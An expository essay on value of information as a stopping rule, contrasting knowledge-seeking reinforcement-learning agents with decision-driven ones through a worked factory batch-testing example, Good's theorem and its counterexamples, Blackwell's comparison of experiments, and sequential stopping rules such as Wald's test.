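# Value of information as a stopping rule: learning enough for a decision instead of learning everything

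## What it means to learn enough for a decision

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain in payoff from making a choice after an observation instead of before it. A doctor can use it to judge whether to order a scan, and an oil company to judge whether to pay for a survey before drilling. It also yields a stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding after each observation whether to observe again or to stop and choose. Under this rule, an agent (a person, firm or program that acts on what it learns) keeps observing only while the value of further evidence exceeds its cost. The agent then stops, even if most of what it could have learned remains unknown.

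Suppose two agents are testing the same batch of machine parts. The first earns reward for every reduction in its uncertainty about the batch. The second gathers evidence only to decide whether to ship the batch or scrap it. At first they look the same to an observer, since both select parts and test them. Once the results clearly enough favor shipping or scrapping, the second agent makes its decision and stops testing. The first still has reason to continue, because it can earn more reward by learning the exact failure rate or which machine made the faulty parts.

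The second kind of goal is a completeness objective, which rewards reducing uncertainty about the whole system without reference to a decision. Progress is measured by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits. Statisticians have long distinguished the two goals. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's information theory to build a measure of this kind and applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions" but to gain knowledge.

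### The knowledge-seeking agent

*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines a theoretical agent whose goal is to gather as much information about the unknown world as possible, which is a clear case of a completeness objective. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a full account of how the world responds to actions, and assigns each a probability. In the case that most interested Orseau and colleagues, the list covers every world whose behaviour, including any randomness, a computer program could describe, and simpler programs get more weight. The agent acts, observes the result and revises the probabilities.

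So far this is standard for a Bayesian learner. The difference lies in the reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write it as

information gain = Ent(beliefs before the observation) − Ent(beliefs after it)

where Ent is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis holds all the probability, and one bit when two hypotheses stand at even odds.

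Nothing in this formula favours stopping. Expected information gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever two hypotheses still in play predict different results for some action the agent could take. The formula has no other term, so it subtracts nothing for making an observation or for the rewards the agent forgoes by continuing to look. As long as some action would help tell the remaining hypotheses apart, the agent does better by its own standard to take it. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau says that for a knowledge-seeker, "exploration is exploitation". Most learning agents face a conflict between using what they know and finding out more. Orseau counts it as an advantage that this conflict disappears here, but the conflict also gives other agents a reason to stop exploring.

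Aslanides and colleagues built small working versions of several such agents and ran them in mazes, by default ten tiles by ten. One tile held a dispenser that gave the agent 100 points with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it, while walking over an empty tile lost it a point. An agent that maximises points should find the dispenser and stay there. The knowledge-seeking agent found it early but was still exploring at step 172, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. Tiles it had already visited still gave it reward, because it kept a separate statistical estimate for each tile and each return visit made that estimate more precise.

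In a simpler version of the experiment, the agent knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. Standing still was one of its five available actions, but the agent had no reason to prefer it because every action now had an expected information gain of zero.

None of this is a design error. An earlier version of the agent, from Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), did have a defect. It could mistake noise for information and, in Orseau's example, stare at a detuned television forever. The 2013 agent does not count noise as information, and it learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, but only because a trap would end its learning. Damage to the thing it studies counts against an action only to the extent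 that the damage leaves less to learn.

A designer can limit exploration from outside. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses BayesExp, Lattimore's hybrid agent, which explores when the information available exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise pursues ordinary reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so is the total information it can gain, and its bursts of exploration therefore become rarer. But the designer chooses the threshold in bits, and a bit about the dispenser counts as much as a bit about an empty corridor.

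### A batch of parts

To tie learning to a choice, one first has to write the choice down. Suppose a factory has made a batch of parts, and the manager must either ship it or scrap it. The batch is either good or bad, and the manager cannot tell which by looking. The numbers are these:

| | Good batch | Bad batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before any test | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Payoff from shipping | +100 | −200 |
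| Payoff from scrapping | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a tested part fails | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The first three rows make up a **decision problem**: a set of options (ship, scrap), a set of possible states of the world (good, bad), beliefs about the states, and a payoff for each option in each state. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Leonard Savage's 1954 version, in which states are ways the world might be that the agent is uncertain about and can't control. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if it gave each state a probability and each outcome a numerical desirability, then took the option with the highest expected desirability. The manager does the same with the payoffs in the table.

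A **belief** is a probability for each state. The manager's starting belief is 0.7 for good and 0.3 for bad. An **observation** is anything the manager can check that gives evidence about the state. The only one available is a test on a single part. The test is informative because a failure is six times as likely in a bad batch as in a good one, as the last row of the table shows. A single failure doesn't prove that the batch is bad, since good batches contain some faulty parts too.

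**Updating** means using Bayes' rule to revise a belief once the result is in. If the manager tests one part from each of 100 such batches, 7 of the 70 good batches will produce a failure, and so will 18 of the 30 bad ones. Good batches therefore account for 7 of the 25 failures, so a failed test lowers the probability that the batch is good from 0.7 to 7/25, or 0.28. Of the 75 passes, 63 come from good batches, so a pass raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.84. The manager can repeat the calculation for each further part from the same batch, starting from the latest belief, provided that parts pass or fail independently of one another given whether the batch is good or bad.

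The **cost** of an observation is whatever the manager gives up to make it, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Here it includes labour, delay and the part itself, which the test destroys. The test is a destructive observation, meaning one that uses up, damages or alters the thing observed.

A value-of-information rule for when to stop testing the batch uses the payoffs and the cost of testing as well as the probability that the batch is good. A rule such as "test ten parts, then choose" ignores the results until the end. "Test until the probability of a good batch passes 0.99 or falls below 0.01" responds to the results, but it would be the same rule whether a bad shipment lost the factory 200 or 2 million.

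The knowledge-seeking agent can study this batch too. It begins with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the batch is good, and a single test removes 0.19 bits on average. That figure would be the same if the loss from a bad shipment were a thousand times larger, or if every payoff were zero. If ten parts in a row pass, the probability of a bad batch falls to about 1 in 7,800, and an eleventh test would yield roughly 0.00014 bits. This gain is tiny but above zero, and the agent has nothing to weigh against it. Whether the manager should run an eleventh test, or even a first, depends on the payoffs and on what a part is worth.

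### A short history

John Maynard Keynes asked in 1921 whether people should prefer to act on the one of two equal probabilities that rests on more evidence, and said the question seemed "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an answer in a short note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. The note, published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), proves that free knowledge is worth having in expectation. Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, which, as Torsell shows, the later literature mostly overlooked. The stopping problem arose from wartime weapons testing. A Navy captain complained that a firing trial of fixed length wastes ammunition once one method is obviously better, and Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis took the problem to Abraham Wald. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945)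 gave a rule for accumulating cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide between two actions, with the investigator choosing in advance what risks of a wrong decision to accept. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) ranked experiments across decisions. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, one experiment is at least as informative as another by this standard if every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with it. Savage proved Ramsey's result independently and included the proof in a 1954 textbook. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the value of sampling for business and statistical decisions in 1961, and Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) priced information at the most a decision maker should pay to learn an uncertain quantity before choosing. Philosophers usually cite the result on free evidence in the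 form given by I. J. Good's three-page note of 1967.

### Does a decision limit the looking?

Good's theorem helps show when tying learning to decisions limits how much an agent will probe, and when it fails to. The theorem establishes that a free observation never lowers a coherent agent's expected payoff, and raises it whenever some possible result would change the agent's choice. An agent with a decision to make therefore has reason to skip a test if no result could change what it does, or if a result could but the expected improvement is smaller than the cost of the test.

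Whether someone can stop learning because no result could change the choice depends on how coarse the options are. The manager has only two, so plenty of evidence about the batch will shift the probabilities a little without changing which option is better, and that evidence is worth nothing to the decision. In Ramsey's proof, the agent instead adjusts continuous quantities to suit its beliefs, as a manager might who could set the price or the length of the warranty. Almost any shift in belief then moves the best action slightly, and Ramsey found that the gain is zero only if the evidence is irrelevant. Such an agent can use nearly everything it could learn about the batch, so its reason to stop has to be the cost of learning more.

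A cost limits testing only if the agent counts it. If the manager leaves out the destroyed parts, testing looks cheaper than it is, and following the rule will lead to too much testing. If the manager leaves out every cost, then under Good's theorem the manager has no reason to refuse any test.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and stop exploring too early. In a larger maze, Aslanides and colleagues ran an agent that explored only to gain reward. It explored much of the maze, settled at a mediocre dispenser and never found the better one. Leike and Hutter attribute this tendency in reward-seeking agents to impatience, because an agent that cares more about the present than the future explores too little. The agent in the maze also planned only a few steps ahead. Given that limit and its beliefs, stopping may well have been its best choice. A knowledge-seeking agent would have kept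 exploring and might have found the better dispenser, but it would not have stayed there to collect the reward.

Finally, a value-of-information calculation always depends on a **decision set**, which consists of the choices the calculation takes into account and the options for each. The manager's decision set contains one choice, between shipping and scrapping the batch. If the manager also considers whether to repair the machine that made the parts, tests of the same batch that were worthless for the shipping decision may become worth their cost.

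## How to calculate what an observation is worth

With the decision set limited to one choice, ship or scrap, pricing a test of the batch takes only arithmetic. The calculation starts from what the manager can expect without any test:

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

In this formula, a is an option, s is a state, p(s) is the manager's probability for that state, and u(a, s) is the payoff from option a in that state. The sum over states gives an option's expected payoff, and max takes the highest of these. Shipping has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, compared with 0 for scrapping. A manager who cannot test should therefore ship, and V₀ is 10. Shipping is better than scrapping whenever the probability of a good batch is above 2/3.

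The value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing:

EVPI = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − V₀

The manager now picks the best option for each state before averaging instead of after. Shipping a good batch yields 100 and scrapping a bad one yields 0, which averages to 70, so EVPI is 70 − 10 = 60. No evidence about the state of the batch can be worth more than 60. If an inspector asks 65 for a report, the manager can refuse without asking how reliable the inspector is.

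If the inspector asks 40, reliability matters, and the manager needs the value of sample information (EVSI), the expected gain from one particular imperfect observation:

EVSI = Σₓ p(x) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | x) · u(a, s) − V₀

The new symbols are x, a possible result; p(x), the probability of getting it; and p(s | x), the probability of state s after seeing x, which comes from Bayes' rule. If the observation costs c, then

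net value = EVSI − c

You can do this sum by hand if there are only a few possible results. When there are many, analysts usually simulate thousands of results, find the best option after each one, and average the payoffs.

The value of an observation depends on the decision it informs. *The Value of Information and Control*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of an agent that must decide whether to call for help about a possible fire. The agent can first check for smoke. Checking lowers its utility by 20 units and brings no direct reward, but the best policy is still to check when someone has reported a problem. Learning whether someone has tampered with the alarm is worth 1.3 units if the agent finds out before deciding whether to call, and 1.7 if it finds out before deciding whether to check for smoke.

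### Solving the batch problem

After a pass, the belief is 0.84 and shipping has an expected payoff of 0.84 × 100 − 0.16 × 200 = 52. After a failure, the belief is 0.28 and the expected payoff of shipping is −116, so the manager would scrap the batch for a payoff of 0. Three tests in four end in a pass, so testing one part before choosing yields 0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 0 = 39 on average. Shipping untested yields 10 on average, so the test is worth 39 − 10 = 29.

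The same steps, repeated from each new belief, give the value of the next test:

| Results so far | Probability of a good batch | Best option now | Its expected payoff | Value of one more test | Information gain from it (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | Ship | 10 | 29 | 0.192 |
| One pass | 0.84 | Ship | 52 | 10.8 | 0.131 |
| Two passes | 0.92 | Ship | 76.6 | 0.15 | 0.074 |
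| One failure | 0.28 | Scrap | 0 | 0 | 0.165 |

The value drops sharply from 10.8 to 0.15 because a failure after two passes is unlikely, and switching to scrapping in response would save very little. The failure has only a 14% chance of happening. It would lower the probability of a good batch to 0.663, just under the break-even point of 0.667, so shipping would lose only about 1 on average.

Suppose each test costs 8. The first test then has a net value of 21, and if the part passes, the second has a net value of 2.8. After two passes, a third test is worth only 0.15 before subtracting its cost. The one-step rule says to stop when the next single observation is worth less than it costs, so the manager stops testing and ships the batch. About 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the batch remain, and the manager has examined only the two parts destroyed in testing.

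A manager who follows this rule, and scraps the batch as soon as a part fails, earns 33.1 per batch on average after paying for the tests, over three times the payoff from shipping untested. The manager still scraps 19% of good batches, and about 8% of the batches shipped are bad. Further testing would make these mistakes rarer or at least better understood, but when the manager stops, no single further test is worth 8.

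### More bits, less value

After a first failure, one more test would yield about 0.165 bits. That is more than the 0.131 bits from a second test after a pass, which is worth 10.8. Yet the test after a failure is worth nothing. If the next part passes, the probability of a good batch rises from 0.28 to 0.47, and if it fails, the probability falls to 0.06. Both are below 2/3, so the manager scraps the batch either way. (Three passes in a row would change the choice, so tests that are worthless singly can be valuable together.)

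The uncertainty matters to the decision. At a belief of 0.28, EVPI is 28, because 28% of such batches are good and scrapping a good one forgoes 100. But a single test is too weak to show the manager which batches are good.

A pass after a failure would also leave the manager more uncertain, since 0.47 is closer to even odds than 0.28. Information gain is never negative on average, but a particular result can make an agent less certain. Similarly, the average gain in payoff is never negative, but a particular result can lead to a lower payoff. If the first part from a good batch fails, the manager scraps the batch, but would have earned 100 by not looking.

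### Good's theorem

Such bad luck never outweighs the benefit on average, provided the looking is free. This is Good's theorem, and the batch is enough to show how the proof works. The manager's expected payoff from each option divides into the part that comes from cases where the tested part passes and the part that comes from cases where it fails:

| | Part passes | Part fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
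| Ship | 39 | −29 | 10 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best option in each column | 39 | 0 | 39 |

Without a test, the manager has to take a whole row, and the better row totals 10. With a test, the manager can take the best entry in each column. The test is worth 29 because it lets the manager avoid the −29.

The general proof uses g(a, x), the part of option a's expected payoff that comes from cases where the result is x. If a* is the option the agent would choose without looking, V₀ is the sum of g(a*, x) over all results. An agent that looks first chooses the option with the largest g(a, x) for whichever x occurs. That largest value is at least g(a*, x), because a* is one of the options. Summing over all results, the agent that looks expects at least V₀. It expects strictly more if some possible result makes another option better than a*.

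Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to taxation. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country, or give each state the regime that works best there. The second policy cannot do worse, since every state could still receive the national regime.

The proof is three lines long but relies on several assumptions. Skyrms states some of them in *The Value of Knowledge*, and later critics found others.

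- The agent has a single probability for each state and ranks options by expected payoff.
- It will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option, and it is certain in advance that it will do both.
- Looking costs nothing and leaves the payoff of every option in every state as it was.
- Looking does not alter the state or take away an option. Skyrms's counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure that it is.
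- The state does not depend on which option the agent takes, or on whether it looks.
- The possible results exclude one another, and the agent learns exactly which one has occurred.
- The agent eventually chooses.

The last assumption matters most for a stopping rule. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can always put off its decision. If it accepts free information every time, it never acts. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after an observation, so it doesn't support a policy that never reaches a choice. Skyrms therefore argues that we have to evaluate a whole strategy of deliberation, including the chance that it ends without a decision.

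Other assumptions can be relaxed. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when the agent cannot state its evidence as a neat fact, provided it trusts the way its beliefs will change. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will end up 80% confident of something, it should now be 80% confident of that thing under that supposition. Ulysses fails this condition before he hears the sirens, because he expects their song to persuade him that the rocks are safe. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that even an agent merely uncertain whether it will update by Bayes' rule can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information.

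### When free evidence can hurt

Some of the best-known exceptions involve agents that don't assign a single probability to each state. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe ten black and ten white marbles divided between two urns, ten in each, in unknown proportions. A coin toss picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns anything else, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected payoff of 1.

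Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin picked. It has no idea what that urn contains, so its probability for black widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The expected payoff of the bet can then be anywhere from −1 to 3. A cautious agent that judges each option by its lowest expected payoff will refuse the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, it will pay up to 1 to avoid being told which urn it is. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had published a similar case in 2008, and Grünwald and Halpern argue more generally in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that agents with sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information.

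Bradley and Steele blame the cautious rule. They recommend a more permissive one, which excludes an option only if some alternative has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set. They picture the set as a committee with one member for each probability. By Good's theorem, each member would want to learn if it controlled the later choice, but none does, so the committee may hesitate. The permissive rule never excludes an option that some member considers best, and from this they prove that accepting free evidence is always permitted. The rule also permits paying to avoid the evidence, and they argue that no plausible rule for such agents does better. An agent that follows it never has to refuse free evidence, but the rule doesn't tell the agent whether to make one more observation.

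A second group of exceptions comes from attitudes to risk. Ahmed and Salow use a version of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which most people depart from expected payoff. A fair lottery draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice, option A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| First choice, option B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
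| Second choice, option C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, option D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, because a 10% chance of five million seems better than an 11% chance of one million. They also prefer D to C, because D guarantees a million. Suppose such a person can find out whether the ticket is above 11 before choosing. If it is, the choice no longer matters in either pair. If it is not, A becomes the same gamble as C, and B the same as D, so the person must rank both pairs the same way. That means reversing one of the original preferences, or at least becoming indifferent. In one of the two choices, finding out can therefore only lead to an option the person originally liked less.

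These preferences violate independence, the principle that a payoff two options share should not affect which of them is better. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that every violation of independence produces some choice in which the agent avoids information. This can be read as a reason to obey independence, but the reply is that evidence can mislead, and a cautious agent may care about that risk more than expected payoff allows. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that gathering more evidence is not instrumentally rational when the gains from good evidence don't offset the risk of misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if the kind of risk-avoidance Buchak defends is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even by the standards of inquiry. They therefore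 reject the compromise that refusing evidence is rational in practice but still a failing in an inquirer.

I would not treat the appeal of free evidence as settling this dispute, and the report's manager does not need it settled.

 The manager has one probability for each state and ranks options by expected payoff, so neither the urns nor the lottery describes the batch.

Inexact observation could leave even an agent like that worse off. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position down to three neighbouring ones, with the true one in the middle. The agent can bet 60 cents on the position being odd or even, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Without looking, neither bet is worth taking. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same thing happens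 wherever the hand is: the agent bets the wrong way. Ahmed and Salow concede that the problem disappears if a glance makes the agent confident enough of the middle position. Another objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is, in which case they could work out where the hand is.

They defend a principle they call Conditionality in place of Good's theorem. Under this principle, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The manager could do this by writing down "ship if the part passes, scrap if it fails" before the test. The possible plans include shipping whatever happens and scrapping whatever happens, so being able to choose from all of them can't make the manager worse off. The principle also holds for the lottery, because the agent chooses the entire plan in advance instead of leaving the choice to a later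 self with different preferences.

Fixing a plan doesn't help when the state depends on the agent's behavior. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take just an opaque box, or also take a second box with a visible $1,000. A good predictor has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the second box. Suppose the agent may peek into the opaque box first, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer. Evidential decision theory values an act by the outcome the agent should expect on learning that it will perform that act. Skyrms explains that an agent following this theory will refuse to peek, because it knows that after peeking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

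Skyrms argues that the theorem holds in causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. Schwarz disagrees in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In one of his cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take without evidence, and has put a dollar there. Someone else offers the agent a note naming the box with the dollar, and the note is 90% reliable. An agent that ignores the note gets the dollar, while one that reads it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The formula for V₀ gives only 50 cents for choosing without the note, because an agent with no idea which box holds the dollar values each at 50 cents, even though its uninformed choice is certain to win.

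In games, other people can react to someone being informed. Suppose the manager can sell the batch or keep it. A good batch is worth 100 to buyers and 80 to the factory, and a bad one is worth nothing to anybody. Competing buyers will offer 70 for an untested batch, and the manager will accept, since keeping it is worth only 56 on average. Now suppose the buyers know that the manager has learned the true state. At 70, the manager would sell only a bad batch, so the buyers offer nothing. The manager keeps the good batches and averages 56, 14 less than before. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using the market for used cars.

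If the manager could learn the state in secret, the buyers would still offer 70. The manager would keep good batches, sell bad ones and average 77, a gain of 7. So Good's theorem holds if other people's behaviour stays the same, and the loss comes from the buyers' reaction. A similar case is a friend's offer to reveal the plot of a crime novel. Schwarz counts it as a counterexample, but Bradley and Steele reply that the evidence is not free, because knowing the ending makes reading the book worth less. On their reading, an agent should subtract such losses when calculating what an observation is worth.

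### Comparing tests across decisions

Even where Good's theorem holds, it only compares looking with not looking, so it can't be used to choose between two tests. Blackwell's theorem can, but only when the ranking is the same for every decision. It treats a test as a list of the probabilities of each result in each state. One test is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if someone could produce the second test's results from the first's by adding noise, without knowing the state. For example, if a careless clerk records one test result in ten the wrong way round, the clerk's record is a noisy version of the test. The record is worth 22.2 to the manager, against 29 for the accurate result, and no change in the payoffs or starting beliefs could make it worth more than the accurate result.

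Most pairs of experiments do not stand in this relation. Suppose the factory also has a scanner that never rejects a part from a good batch and rejects 40% of parts from bad ones. The original test catches more bad batches but raises some false alarms, and neither is a noisy version of the other. Which one the manager should prefer depends on the loss from shipping a bad batch:

| | Value if a bad shipment loses 200 | Value if a bad shipment loses 50 | Information gain (bits) |
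| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 29 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Scanner | 24 | 6 | 0.24 |

When a bad shipment is very costly, catching more bad batches is worth some false alarms. When it costs less, scrapping good batches by mistake matters more, and the scanner is better. No single usefulness score could rank the tests correctly in both columns. Information gain ranks the scanner first in both because it measures value for a specific task, where the agent assigns a probability to each state and its payoff depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave the true state. An agent that maximises information gain therefore chooses tests as if that task were its actual decision about the batch.

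## When to stop: from the value of one observation to a stopping rule

The simplest way to turn these values into a stopping rule is to fix the number of tests in advance. The manager calculates the expected earnings per batch for each number of tests, subtracts the cost of the tests and picks the number with the highest result. Before testing costs, the manager can expect 10 with no tests, 39 with one, 47.1 with two, 47.2 with three and 55.6 with four. If each test costs 8, two tests are best, with an expected 31.1 per batch after testing costs.

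Health economists can choose the size of a clinical trial in the same way. Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, explain that each extra patient adds less value than the one before, so the best size is the one at which the expected benefit of adding another patient equals the cost. In the batch problem, the value added by each test doesn't fall steadily. The third test adds 0.1, but the fourth adds 8.4, because with four results it is still worth shipping after one failure. If tests cost 4 each, a manager who stopped adding tests at the first one that didn't pay for itself would settle on two and earn 39.1, when four would earn 39.6.

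A fixed sample also wastes tests. When the first part fails, the manager still pays for a second test that can't change the decision. The one-step rule avoids this waste, and that is why it earned 33.1. But it looks only at the next test. Under full look-ahead, the manager stops only when no plan of further tests is worth its expected cost, which earns more again:

| Rule | Average payoff if a test costs 8 | Average payoff if a test costs 5 |
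| --- | --- | --- |
| Ship without testing | 10 | 10 |
| Best fixed sample (two tests) | 31.1 | 37.1 |
| One-step rule | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| Full look-ahead | 34.6 | 42.6 |

### After a failed part

The one-step rule does worse when tests are valuable only in combination, as they are after a first failure. Suppose a test costs 5 and the probability of a good batch has fallen to 0.28. One pass would raise it to 0.47 and a second to 0.663, just below break-even. A third would raise it to 0.82, where shipping has an expected payoff of 44.7.

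The manager could test up to three more parts and scrap the batch at the first failure. All three parts pass about 25% of the time, so this plan is worth 0.25 × 44.7 = 11.2 before costs. It usually ends early and takes 1.88 tests on average, which cost 9.4, so the manager gains 1.8 by continuing. The next test on its own is worth 0, so a manager following the one-step rule would scrap the batch and lose that gain.

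Backward induction is the standard way to find such plans. The manager sets a limit on the number of tests, works out the best choice at the limit, and then steps back one test at a time. At each belief p, the value of the position is

V(p) = max{ best payoff from choosing now, −c + expected V after the next result }

where c is the cost of a test. With a limit of three more tests, the calculation after a failure runs up this table from the bottom row:

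| Results so far | Probability of a good batch | Payoff from choosing now | Payoff from testing on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One failure | 0.28 | 0 | 1.8 |
| One failure, one pass | 0.47 | 0 | 12.6 |
| One failure, two passes | 0.663 | 0 | 27.7 |
| One failure, three passes | 0.82 | 44.7 | Limit reached |

In the third row, for example, the next part has a 73% chance of passing, so continuing to test is worth 0.73 × 44.7 − 5, or 27.7. If the manager lifts the limit, the position after one failure is worth 5.5 instead of 1.8, because another test would be worth buying even after three passes.

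At a cost of 8, scrapping the batch after a first failure is correct, but the one-step rule goes wrong when the first part passes and the second fails. The probability of a good batch is then 0.47. One more pass wouldn't change the choice, but two more would, and the best plan from that point is worth 11.1 after costs.

The one-step rule can make an agent stop too early but never too late. Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* points out that if taking one more observation and then stopping is better than stopping now, continuing must be right. If it isn't better, a longer plan still might be. An analyst who values observations one at a time can also undervalue them when deciding what to pay. *The Value of Information in Some Variations of the Stopping Problem* gives an example in which a model that ignores later decisions severely underestimates the value of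 information.

### Why a little evidence can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If a larger amount is worth something, the value of information must rise at an increasing rate over some range, so returns do not diminish from the start.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces this to a limited number of options. Each option is best over a range of beliefs, and weak evidence leaves the agent's belief inside the range where it started. After a first failure, the manager's belief is well inside the range where scrapping is best.

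Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that because of the nonconcavity, a buyer won't purchase small quantities of information, and a slight fall in its price can move the buyer from purchasing none to purchasing a lot. They also give an example in which each additional observation is worth more than the last, so measuring information by the number of observations doesn't remove the nonconcavity.

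The result has exceptions. An agent who is exactly indifferent between two options can benefit from very weak evidence, because any shift in belief breaks the tie. A small chance of conclusive evidence can also be valuable, even if it provides little information on average. Suppose that after a first failure the manager has a 1% chance of learning the true state of the batch. Perfect information is worth 28 at this belief, so that chance is worth 0.28. Yet it provides less than 0.01 bits on average, far fewer than the ordinary test that is worth nothing.

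Whitmeyer uses this freedom to overturn the result. He measures the quantity of information by how far it is expected to move beliefs (expected reduction in entropy is one such measure), and lets the agent pick the most useful experiment of each size. The first small amount then always has positive marginal value, and returns never increase. If instead an adversary picks the least useful experiment of each size, small amounts are worthless at almost every starting belief. The manager's case falls between these two, since only one kind of test is available and it comes in whole units.

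### When looking one step ahead is enough

The one-step rule is much easier to apply than full look-ahead, so it helps to know when the two agree. Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, introduced the condition now known as the monotone case. A problem is monotone if, once the next observation is not worth its cost, no later observation will be either, whatever the results. In a monotone problem with a limit on the number of observations, the one-step rule is optimal.

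The proof is by backward induction. Suppose that taking one more observation and then stopping is worse than stopping now. In a monotone problem, the same will be true at every later stage, so the agent should stop at the last stage before the limit. At the stage before that, continuing can only mean taking one observation and then stopping, which is again worse than stopping immediately. Repeating the argument back to the present shows that the agent should stop now.

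The batch problem isn't monotone. After a first failure, the next test is worth 0, but if the manager runs two more tests anyway and both parts pass, the test after those is worth 32.7.

The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* solve a monotone example from Morris DeGroot's 1970 textbook, in which each observation either identifies the true state or reveals nothing. Suppose the manager could send parts to a laboratory that gives a conclusive verdict on the batch half the time and a blank report otherwise. A blank report leaves the belief at 0.7, so the next analysis is still worth 30. After a verdict, any further analysis is worth nothing. At a cost of 8 per analysis, the manager should keep paying until a verdict arrives. On average, this takes two analyses and earns 54 after costs, compared with 39 for the best fixed number of analyses.

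Looking two steps ahead does not always give the best stopping point when a problem fails the condition. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which an agent estimates an average rate, and both error and observations count as losses. For one choice of numbers, an agent that looks one or two observations ahead would stop before taking any, although it would do better to take one and then, if the result warrants it, another 40.

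Without a limit on the number of observations, the monotone condition is not enough either. *Sequential Decisions* describes a game in which a player flips a fair coin for a prize that slightly more than doubles after every win and falls to zero at the first loss. One more flip always has a positive expected gain, so a player who follows the one-step rule keeps flipping until the prize is gone. The game has no best stopping rule, because planning to stop one flip later is always slightly better. A rule based on expected gain therefore doesn't guarantee a good stopping point if the possible gains grow without bound.

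### Wald's test as two thresholds

In the batch problem, full look-ahead reduces to a simple rule that goes back to Wald's sequential test. The tester tracks the probability of the results so far if the batch is good, divided by their probability if it is bad. Each pass multiplies this ratio by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each failure divides it by 6. The tester stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit. In Wald's version, the limits follow from the error risks that the investigator accepts.

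Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick gave the test a Bayesian form in 1949. According to the textbook chapter *Stopping*, their paper dealt with limitations in Wald's proof that the test is optimal, and introduced the method of backward induction on which dynamic programming rests. Multiplying the running ratio by the starting odds of 7 to 3 gives the current odds that the batch is good, so limits on the ratio become limits on the manager's belief. The manager ships above the upper threshold, scraps below the lower one and tests in between. Payoffs and the cost of a test determine where the thresholds lie:

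| | Keep testing if a test costs 8 | Keep testing if a test costs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-step rule | From 0.52 to 0.86 | From 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Full look-ahead | From 0.31 to 0.88 | From 0.19 to 0.93 |

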